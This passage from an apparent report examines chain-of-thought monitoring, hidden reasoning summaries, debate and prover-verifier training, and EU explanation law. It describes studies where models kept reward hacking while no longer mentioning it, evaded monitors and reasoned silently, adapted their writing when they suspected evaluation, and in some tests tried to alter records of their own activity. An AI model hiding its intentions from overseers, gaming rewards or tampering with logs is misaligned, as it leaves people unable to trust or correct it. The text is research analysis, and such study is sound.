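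A grader can check whether a word or hint influenced an answer by running the model again without it. That wouldn't work for a goal the model acquired in training, because developers can't remove a goal they don't know about, and no log records it. The grader could then only reward confessions that seemed true, so a model could earn the reward by confessing whatever the grader was likely to believe. The human simulator in the diamond thought experiment would earn its reward in the same way.

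Developers would then have to hope that honesty learned on questions they can check carries over to questions they can't. The study by Li and others is encouraging, because learning to admit small factual mistakes led models to admit hidden objectives too. But the researchers could tell that these admissions were true because they already knew the objectives.

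## Reasoning kept for overseers and summaries shown to users

A model rewarded for confessions that seem true may learn to say what its graders find convincing. Developers can avoid creating the same problem in the chain of thought by not grading it, and OpenAI and Google both say that this is their policy. They and other developers also withhold most of the raw text from the public. Their monitors read the chain of thought itself, while users see a reasoning summary, which is shortened and reworded, usually by a second model.

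### Why developers hide the raw text

OpenAI introduced this arrangement in September 2024 with o1, its first model trained to reason at length. Its safety reason was that developers can monitor a readable and faithful chain of thought for misconduct, such as manipulating the user. This works only if the model can write its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI would not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or suit users' tastes. But it did not want to show users the unfiltered text. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", and acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. To partly make up for these, it taught the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer.

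The safety reason for hiding a chain of thought from users is indirect, since a monitor can read it either way. Some raw reasoning is rambling or alarming, and a company whose customers read it every day would want to train the model to write something more presentable. Hiding the text mainly removes that temptation. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, even training a model to keep its reasoning short, readable or consistent in style could make the text a less reliable record. A second model can instead write tidy summaries for users and leave the original unchanged.

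Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold the full reasoning from users, because competitors can train their own models on it, a practice known as distillation. In early 2025, Muennighoff and others trained an open model on only 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model, and it beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. Around the same time, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's head of product, said publicly that showing the whole chain of thought would lead to this kind of copying.

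Google let developers read Gemini's raw reasoning in AI Studio, a website for testing prompts, until May 2025, when it replaced it with summaries. Developers protested on Google's forum. They had used the raw reasoning to find out why a prompt went wrong, and complained that a summary left them guessing. Google's staff replied that the change was cosmetic and did not affect the model's performance, but accepted that the raw text was valuable to developers. Google was treating the developers as users, although they were doing a modest kind of oversight, like the engineers who had used heatmaps to check their detectors.

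Anthropic made a similar change that month. It had shown the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with Claude 4 it began using a smaller model to summarise the longest chains of thought. It said that only about 5% of chains of thought were long enough to need summarising, and it offered the raw text to some developers by arrangement. In August 2026 Duzan and Cooper Stickland could still give their monitor only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning.

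Models with downloadable weights are the main exception. Anyone who runs one, including OpenAI's own gpt-oss models, can read everything it writes.

### What users and outside researchers lose

A summary adds a second step at which information can disappear. Suppose that the bank's language model relies on the postcode in 100 decisions, and that its chain of thought mentions this in 40 of them. If the summariser keeps 70% of those mentions, the bank's monitor, which reads the chain of thought, has 40 chances to notice the problem, and a loan officer who reads the summaries has 28. Even an unbiased summariser can lose these mentions, because it must leave out most of the text and a passing remark about a postcode is easy to miss among paragraphs about debts. But if the bank chose its summariser by asking which summaries people liked, the summariser might mainly omit the remarks that people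 would object to.

Users who see only summaries may not miss the raw traces. In the experiment with science problems, people said that summaries helped them more often than raw traces did.

Outside researchers can no longer check a developer's claims about its own models. Much of their work therefore uses models with public weights, which are usually some way behind the best commercial ones. Developers can reduce this problem by giving selected outsiders more access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, has examined whether OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their reasoning. However, these arrangements don't help researchers who have no agreement with the developer.

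OpenAI's evaluations showed that overseers gain a good deal from reading the raw reasoning, and Guan and colleagues call this monitoring an important part of the company's safety strategy. But overseers would gain just as much if users could read the reasoning too. Hiding it from users contributes to safety only if doing so keeps developers from training the reasoning to look good. That is a reasonable argument for showing summaries to the general public, but a weak one for withholding the original from a researcher who asks for it, which the commercial motive probably explains better.

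### What happens when developers grade the reasoning

The best-known evidence that training can make a model's reasoning less useful to overseers comes from OpenAI, where Baker and others studied a reasoning model in 2025 as it learned programming tasks. The model often wrote in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat on the tests, so a second model could catch it by reading that reasoning. The researchers then penalised the model whenever its reasoning revealed such an intention. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but largely stopped writing about it.

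The penalty depended on the monitor's alarm, which a model can avoid by behaving well or by leaving no evidence of bad behaviour for the monitor to find. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses this incentive in a more general setting. An agent earns a reward for completing its mission and receives a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for success and loses 2 for each detected violation. It succeeds 40% of the time if it keeps the rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them. If the chance of detection is d, breaking the rules earns 0.9 − 2d points on average and keeping them earns 0.4, so the agent scores higher by breaking them whenever d is below 25%.

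Training can therefore make violations more likely. If the agent's violations initially have a 30% chance of detection, it does better by keeping the rules, but if training makes it harder to catch and the chance falls to 20%, it does better by breaking them. Baum accepts that a better monitor would help, but thinks the resulting contest may be too dangerous for overseers to lose even once.

#### An accident at Google

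In October 2026 Google disclosed an accidental version of the experiment in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the course of training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking rose by a relative 26%, while the frequency of words related to hacking fell by a relative 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

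A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning became. It treats the first figure as a count of hacks and sets the starting number at 100:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks in total | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the model did not mention | 11 | 46 |

The total number of hacks rose, and the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. But an overseer who counted only the hacks it mentioned would have reported a fall of about 10%, and one who counted words related to hacking would have reported a much larger fall. Nearly two-thirds of the hacks were still mentioned in the chain of thought at the end, so reading it remained somewhat useful, though misleading about the trend.

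In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the silence about hacking, although it comes from a single comparison. It does not show that grading the reasoning also caused the extra hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

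OpenAI made a similar mistake with models it released. In 2026 an automated check found that some training runs for several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, had accidentally graded their chains of thought. OpenAI's analyses found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The effect probably depends on how strong the pressure is and whether the grader penalises admissions, so a small amount of accidental grading need not make a model's reasoning useless for monitoring. Both companies were already showing users summaries when they discovered these mistakes. Hiding the raw reasoning from users may make developers less tempted to polish it, but it does not prevent errors in the training code.

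### How rewarding only the answer can still affect the reasoning

A developer who grades only the answer may still change the reasoning, an effect Marks and others called "feedback spillover". *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways this can happen.

Suppose the bank wants its language model to stop mentioning postcodes in letters to applicants. It gives each letter 1 point if it leaves them out and 0 otherwise, and the grader never sees the chain of thought. The model is more likely to mention the postcode in a letter if it has just discussed it in its reasoning, perhaps 30% of the time compared with 5% otherwise. Letters that follow such reasoning therefore average 0.70 points, while the rest average 0.95, so training makes reasoning about the postcode less common. This is conditional spillover, and it occurs because the contents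 of the reasoning and the answer are correlated.

Parametric spillover occurs because the same network writes both the letters and the reasoning. When training adjusts the network's connections to keep postcodes out of letters, the network may also leave them out of its reasoning, out of habit. The model could still use the postcode to make its decisions. The *Roadmap* gives the example of penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output, which can suppress mentions of cheating in the chain of thought while the cheating continues.

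These examples involve a penalty on what the answer says. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found a problem that needs no such penalty. They trained three models with public weights on three tasks, each with a reward that contradicted the instructions:

| Task | What the instructions asked for | What earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
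| Judging | Fair scores for two responses that people liked equally | Favouring the response by Gemini over the one by Claude |
| Programming | A program that passes all the tests | A program that passes some of the tests but not all |

They also trained a control copy of each model with a reward that matched the instructions. By the end of training, the models with the flawed rewards did what the reward favoured 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the controls. Another language model then read the instructions and the chain of thought and judged whether the model was pursuing some other aim. It flagged only 18% of the hacks. Its monitorability score for recognising which reward a model had been trained on averaged 0.17, below the 0.25 expected from flagging half of all cases at random.

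Some of the reasoning contradicted the result. On the writing task, models reasoned mainly about staying within the length limit, then wrote up to three times as much as it allowed. Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model reasons about what its prompt says, while the reward shapes its final output. Nothing in training requires the reasoning to match the output. The loan model could likewise learn from past decisions to mark down applicants from certain postcodes while its chain of thought carefully discussed the bank's policy.

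The experiment is a harsh test because the rewards were nearly the opposite of the instructions and the monitor did not see the answers. Most flaws in real rewards are subtler. An overseer could have caught the first kind of hack by counting the words in the answer. But overseers most need to read the reasoning when they cannot easily check the answer, and flawed rewards are hard to avoid on complicated tasks.

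Baum argues that rewarding outcomes can also favour motivated reasoning. If a model convinces itself that a safety rule doesn't apply, and is then rewarded for acting on that belief, training reinforces the argument as well as the action. An overseer might find such reasoning harder to judge than an open statement of intent to cheat, because each step could sound sincere.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, however, reports that training on answers a program can verify may make reasoning more monitorable, even when no one is aiming for that. Whether training makes reasoning more or less monitorable probably depends on the tasks. When a task is difficult and its reward matches the instructions, useful reasoning helps the model earn the reward. In Yan and Hewitt's tasks, the model earned its reward by ignoring the instructions, so thinking about them could not help.

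#### Training reasoning to be informative

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy for developers who do not know that their reward is flawed. A language model reads samples that earned different rewards during training and proposes descriptions of what the reward favours. The researchers add the description that most helps an untrained model earn the reward to the training prompts. Models tend to reason about their prompts, so including the description leads them to reason about the reward. On the programming task, one model's reasoning included "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The models still hacked the reward, but an overseer could see this and correct the reward.

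In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a more direct approach, which rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model cheats on half of its tasks. The mutual information between its reasoning and its cheating is zero if the reasoning looks the same either way, and one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) if the reasoning always reveals whether it cheated. The reward doesn't require a monitor, so training doesn't teach the model to satisfy one.

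The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, including training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. This is encouraging because it addresses the condition from Bayes' rule that a misaligned system's account should differ from a sound one's. However, high mutual information does not guarantee that people can understand the difference. A model could in principle encode its intentions in its choice of synonyms and score just as well. The monitors' better results suggest that this was not the main effect, but a developer using the method on a large scale would have to keep checking for it.

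### From a fragile opportunity to declining monitorability

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called reasoning in human language a new and fragile opportunity for safety. They expected monitors to miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, so they recommended using monitors alongside other safeguards. They also asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect monitorability. The dangers they had in mind could still seem largely avoidable at that point, since a developer can choose not to grade the reasoning.

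OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reports reassuring evidence on whether models can shape their reasoning when asked. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks by pairing ordinary test problems with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write it entirely in lower case. The 13 models they tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% when similar instructions applied to its answer. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but continued to fail.

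Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their success only slightly. Longer reasoning lowered it, and so did some training. One small model's success rate fell by more than a factor of ten while it learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that training on answers leaves the reasoning unconstrained, whereas models are trained extensively to give answers that follow instructions and please people.

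OpenAI cautioned that following a user's instruction is only a stand-in for what a misaligned model might do for its own reasons, and that nobody knew why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, the researchers' summary, adds that current models seem to lack reasons to evade monitors. There was at least one exception to the low scores. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

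By September the discussion had become less optimistic. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. That paper had asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models were. Constantin notes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers report this to the European Commission's AI Office.

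#### Why better models may be harder to read

In November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They measured how well a model can solve problems without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Both abilities should make reasoning less useful to monitors, though the researchers acknowledged that the two measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

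As the models' perplexity fell, they got better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word or word fragment in a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. The purpose of pre-training is to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls on all the leading developers to publish how perplexity and this ability are related in their own models. Some changes to network design also helped models do more without writing out their reasoning.

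This problem is harder to fix than the one Baker and others identified, because a developer can stop grading the chain of thought without losing much, but would have to give up better pre-training to stop this decline. The link is still a correlation, and a model that can solve a problem silently may write out its reasoning anyway, as Dhoot and colleagues saw in most of their models. But overseers would then be relying on the model's tendency to write out reasoning it doesn't need to write.

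The November study also complicates the reassuring result from March, when reinforcement learning sharply reduced a small mathematics model's control over its reasoning. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase that control. The two findings are compatible, since training on mathematics alone gives a model no practice in following instructions, but they mean that more reinforcement learning won't necessarily keep reasoning uncontrolled.

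#### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

The institute had expected some of this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December the institute had measurements from its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

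One of the clearest changes was in how much models could reason without writing it down. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In a separate test with simulated security barriers, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

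Models may also write differently because they suspect that someone is reading. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Raw reasoning was originally attractive partly because the model was not writing it for anyone. When a model adapts its reasoning to an audience, the result is closer to a user-facing explanation, even if no user ever sees it.

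These tests do not show how often models conceal misconduct in ordinary use, because the researchers told models to leave content out or to get past the barriers, and tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. Solving a mathematics problem silently also differs from silently planning something that takes days. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that needed the most complicated actions, and the institute thinks monitoring remains useful where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

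Google acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. In some of OpenAI's tests, agents tried to alter records of their own activity, but their reasoning about doing so remained transparent. METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

If the decline continues, the raw text will be less useful to overseers. The safety reason for keeping it from users will then weaken, but the commercial reason will not, because competitors could still learn from whatever reasoning a model writes down. Developers who withhold the text would have a harder time presenting this as a safety measure, especially if outsiders cannot check how informative it still is.

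## Whether one explanation can serve both users and overseers

Some developers show users a summary of the model's reasoning while their own monitors read the raw reasoning, so the two groups no longer share one text and users get the less reliable one. Researchers have proposed improving what users get by deriving it from an accurate account, or by rewarding persuasive explanations only when they lead people to the truth. Courts and legislators have instead treated users as overseers of their own cases, who need grounds to contest a decision.

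### Adapting an accurate account for its readers

Herman proposed building explanations in two steps. The researcher first produces the most accurate explanation that the chosen format allows, then adapts it to the reader's knowledge and preferences. Herman's example is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. A standard algorithm might produce a tree 40 questions deep, which is too much for anyone to take in, so the researcher cuts it to a depth of ten.

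The researcher can compare the full tree with the model without asking people for their opinion. Tests on people then influence only the adapted tree, and anyone who has both trees can see what the adaptation removed. This is a good answer to the drift that Herman feared, because people's preference for agreeable explanations could no longer distort the accurate account unnoticed.

But someone also has to check the adapted version, and its average accuracy can hide errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose the shortened tree agrees with the bank's model on 9,700 of 10,000 applications. If 400 of the applicants live in penalised postcodes and all 300 disagreements concern them, the tree gets the model's decision wrong for three-quarters of that group. Shortening the tree could easily remove a question about postcodes, since it affects few people. So the check has to cover each affected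 group separately. It also has to cover what readers will conclude, because true statements can mislead, as those in the bank's letter did.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn of another risk. A language model that rewrites an accurate technical explanation in plain language may over-interpret it, leave parts out or invent causes. They recommend restricting what the model can write, for example with a fixed structure, and verifying the result. They think a fluent but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none in high-stakes settings.

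Without such checks, nobody holds the users' version to the standard of the original. Checking a random sample could largely fix this. If 5% of the bank's letters misrepresented the full account, an auditor who compared 60 randomly chosen letters with their full accounts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misrepresentation (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). However, the auditor needs both versions, and outsiders usually cannot compare a commercial model's reasoning summaries with the originals.

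The method also needs an accurate account to start from. A researcher can produce one for a small scoring model. For a language model, the closest available account is often the raw chain of thought, which may omit factors that influenced the answer.

### Making persuasion depend on truth

Selecting explanations by human approval rewards persuasive ones, even when they are wrong. Some researchers have therefore tried to change the rewards so that a model benefits from being persuasive mainly when it is right.

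#### How debate works

In 2018 Irving and others proposed training AI systems through debate. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers to a question, and each can attack the other's claims. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and chooses an answer, and the debater who defended it earns the reward. The proposal assumes that telling the truth in a debate is easier than lying, because an opponent has a reason to expose the lie.

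*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps judges who know less than the debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. In each of three rounds, the two debaters wrote arguments of up to 150 words at the same time, and they could see each other's arguments from earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched it exactly, so the judge knew which ones to trust.

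The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The model argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly:

| What judges saw | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

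Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive. Each model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model that had not seen the story picked the most convincing one. This is selection for approval. As expected, judges with a single adviser became less accurate as advisers became more persuasive, but judges in debates became more accurate.

This was because persuasive debaters gained more when they had the right answer than when they had the wrong one. The researchers measured this on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A player with a rating advantage of D points is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their games. When two copies of the same model debate, the judge's accuracy is how often the copy with the right answer wins, so an accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for being right.

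This is strong evidence that competition can change what gets rewarded under selection for approval. But lies were unusually easy to expose in these debates, because debaters could refute a false claim about the story with a verified quotation. A debate about why a loan model refused someone has no such text to quote, though a debater allowed to rerun the application could use the result in much the same way.

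#### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater might win by making an argument too complicated to refute. Suppose it presents 1,000 steps, each of which looks 99.9% certain to the judge. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, although the judge has no good reason to reject any particular step. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong, and if it challenges one at random, it will probably pick a sound one.

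An argument may persuade a judge who cannot evaluate it, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes prover-estimator debate, a 2025 proposal that aims to reduce this risk. The proposal is theoretical, so its value for real disputes is not yet known.

True claims may also have less of an advantage in debate than Irving and others hoped. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges most when defending their own positions, which supports the assumption behind debate. But defending the opposite position could lead models to write more elaborate, higher-quality arguments. A judge who rewarded argument quality could then reward the wrong side.

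Judges' existing beliefs also affect how much a debate helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after a debate or after hearing from a single adviser. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most. Among those who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% with a single adviser and by 9.9% with a debate. People with sceptical beliefs changed their minds in similar patterns in both formats.

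#### Newer results with human and AI judges

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate without giving the debaters a text that the judges couldn't see (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Non-experts chose between two statements about scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy in another group, which had a single adviser instead of a debate, went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

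The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the comparison with a single adviser is less convincing. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged a debate and 80 consulted an adviser. The debate group started 10 points lower, and the two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8. Carro and colleagues also state that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test gave a p-value of 1.0, which does not support this claim.

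AI judges matter because training requires far more judgements than people could make, but their results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. Panels may help human judges, whose accuracy reached 65.3% when the researchers combined their votes by weight. Panels of AI judges did not improve significantly. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

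These experiments tested whether debate helps judges but did not examine what models learn from it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. The model learned to solve problems as a generator and to argue, as a critic, that the solutions were wrong. A weaker model read the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the generator, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

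In a comparison run without the critic, the generator learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded answers they knew to be correct. The 2-point gain is modest, but the stability is more important in practice, because developers who lack the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

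The critic could also learn to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this, but kept the critic from making some useful points in full. Kenton and colleagues think training through debate would probably teach models to exploit the judge without such limits. In a similar experiment by Wells and others, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

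Debate of this kind also doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful, because the judge ruled on the final answer, not the reasoning in the solution, and never saw either player's chain of thought.

#### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

Prover-verifier training rewards a model for solutions that a weaker system can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried it at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely they were to be correct. Training went through several rounds:

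1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. They told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it had to convince the verifier of a right answer, and in the sneaky role of a wrong one.
3. They added the prover's new solutions, including its successful deceptions, to the examples for training the next verifier, and repeated the process.

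The reward makes persuasion pay only when it matches the role. Suppose the verifier scores a solution 0.8 above the average for that problem. The prover's reward is then:

| | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky prover | −0.8 | +0.8 |

A solution that the verifier scores below average earns −1, whatever the prover's role. The helpful prover therefore loses most when its solution is unconvincing, but it also loses when its solution is convincing and wrong.

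The sneaky prover gives the verifier practice at resisting deception. Kirchner and colleagues define a system as checkable if it is complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no comparable prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. The bank's letter fails soundness because it persuaded the applicant to accept a decision that broke the bank's own policy.

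Over the rounds, sneaky provers took longer to find ways to fool the verifier. The benefits partly carried over to people, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They became better at judging the helpful prover's work and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, though the evidence that they became worse comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The training also produces a model skilled at writing subtly wrong solutions.

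The clearer solutions came with lower accuracy, a tradeoff the researchers call a legibility tax. When they rewarded the prover only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. After prover-verifier training, its solutions were as easy to judge as before any training, but its accuracy rose less than when only correctness was rewarded.

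At least in this form, the method needs a supply of known answers. It also needs a verifier of suitable size, because a very small one made training unstable and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues aim to let people verify a solution while ignoring how the model reasoned, and they argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, but an overseer who suspects a hidden objective also needs to know about the reasoning.

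They suggest that one way to avoid the tax is to let the model reason freely and then write a separate proof for the reader. This resembles Herman's two steps, except that the second step produces a proof rather than an account of the reasoning. The reader can check a proof without seeing the original reasoning, but would need some evidence of that reasoning to check an account of it.

### Giving users grounds to contest a decision

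A person who wants to contest a decision needs some of the information an auditor needs. European law gives people a right to some of it, and an Austrian woman's case shows why an explanation that sounds reasonable is not enough.

#### What the EU Court of Justice required

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too weak. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received indicated that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, which did not explain the refusal.

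Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The Court held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement.

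The judgment therefore requires explanations to be both accurate and intelligible. If the Austrian company had used one procedure to refuse her and described a different one, the description would not satisfy the Court, however clear it was. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

The Court suggested that telling someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result could be enough. Researchers use the same kind of counterfactual test to check explanations, but here a company might send the result to a customer. This can still mislead if the company chooses which changes to report. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have scored 51 without her debts and never mention her postcode. But the Court also requires that people can understand which of their data the company used and, according to its press release *Automated credit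 assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), how the company used them. A letter that omitted the postcode would fail this requirement.

A person can have a right to an accurate explanation without being able to check it. An expert appointed in the Austrian case had recommended giving the woman the formula, the value for each factor, and a list of scores that the company had calculated in the same way over about a year. She could then have tested whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give her a general right to all of this. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An applicant who receives a false but believable explanation may have no reason to ask for it to be checked.

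#### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The organisation, such as a bank, must then give "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, although it may depend on the system's provider for the information.

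The right has little practical force yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but amendments published that July postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for credit assessment, which Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) lists as a high-risk use. The amendments did not postpone Article 86 itself, but people probably cannot rely on it until the rules that define its scope apply.

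Article 86 is less explicit about accuracy than the Court was about the GDPR. "Clear" refers to whether an explanation can be understood, and "main elements" allows the bank to leave things out, though it could hardly leave out a factor that accounted for 15 of the 20 points the applicant lost. In the Austrian case, the Court read "meaningful" as covering both how understandable and how valuable information is. If courts read the word the same way in Article 86, an understandable but false explanation will not be enough.

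Even an accurate explanation leaves the user to act on any fault it reveals. Jessica Newman argues in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* that society should not expect users to decide whether a system's process is good enough or to force changes when it isn't. Students in England understood enough to protest when they learned that an algorithm had based their grades partly on their schools' past results. Newman proposes adding independent auditing and liability, so that someone else has the means to find faults and a reason to fix them.

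#### Judging an explanation by what its reader can do

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues proposed that researchers judge AI systems' explanations of themselves by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They doubt that these explanations are faithful and think existing tests measure faithfulness poorly. For example, a model may change its answer because someone removed a comma, or may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training.

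They do not propose to replace faithfulness, and they state that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also want decision-makers to treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of its reasoning. A medical system, for instance, could present evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. These two positions are consistent only if what has to be faithful depends on how the explanation is used. A doctor can check an argument about a patient against the patient's records, however the model arrived at it, but someone who contests a refusal needs to know the actual reason for it.

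The result also depends on whether researchers measure how successfully people act or only whether they feel able to act. The applicant might have rated the bank's letter highly for its advice, even though following that advice would not have got her a loan. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest experiments that measure the accuracy and quality of people's decisions, which could show that such a letter doesn't help. Their opinion paper reports no such experiment.

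#### When nobody can find out what happened

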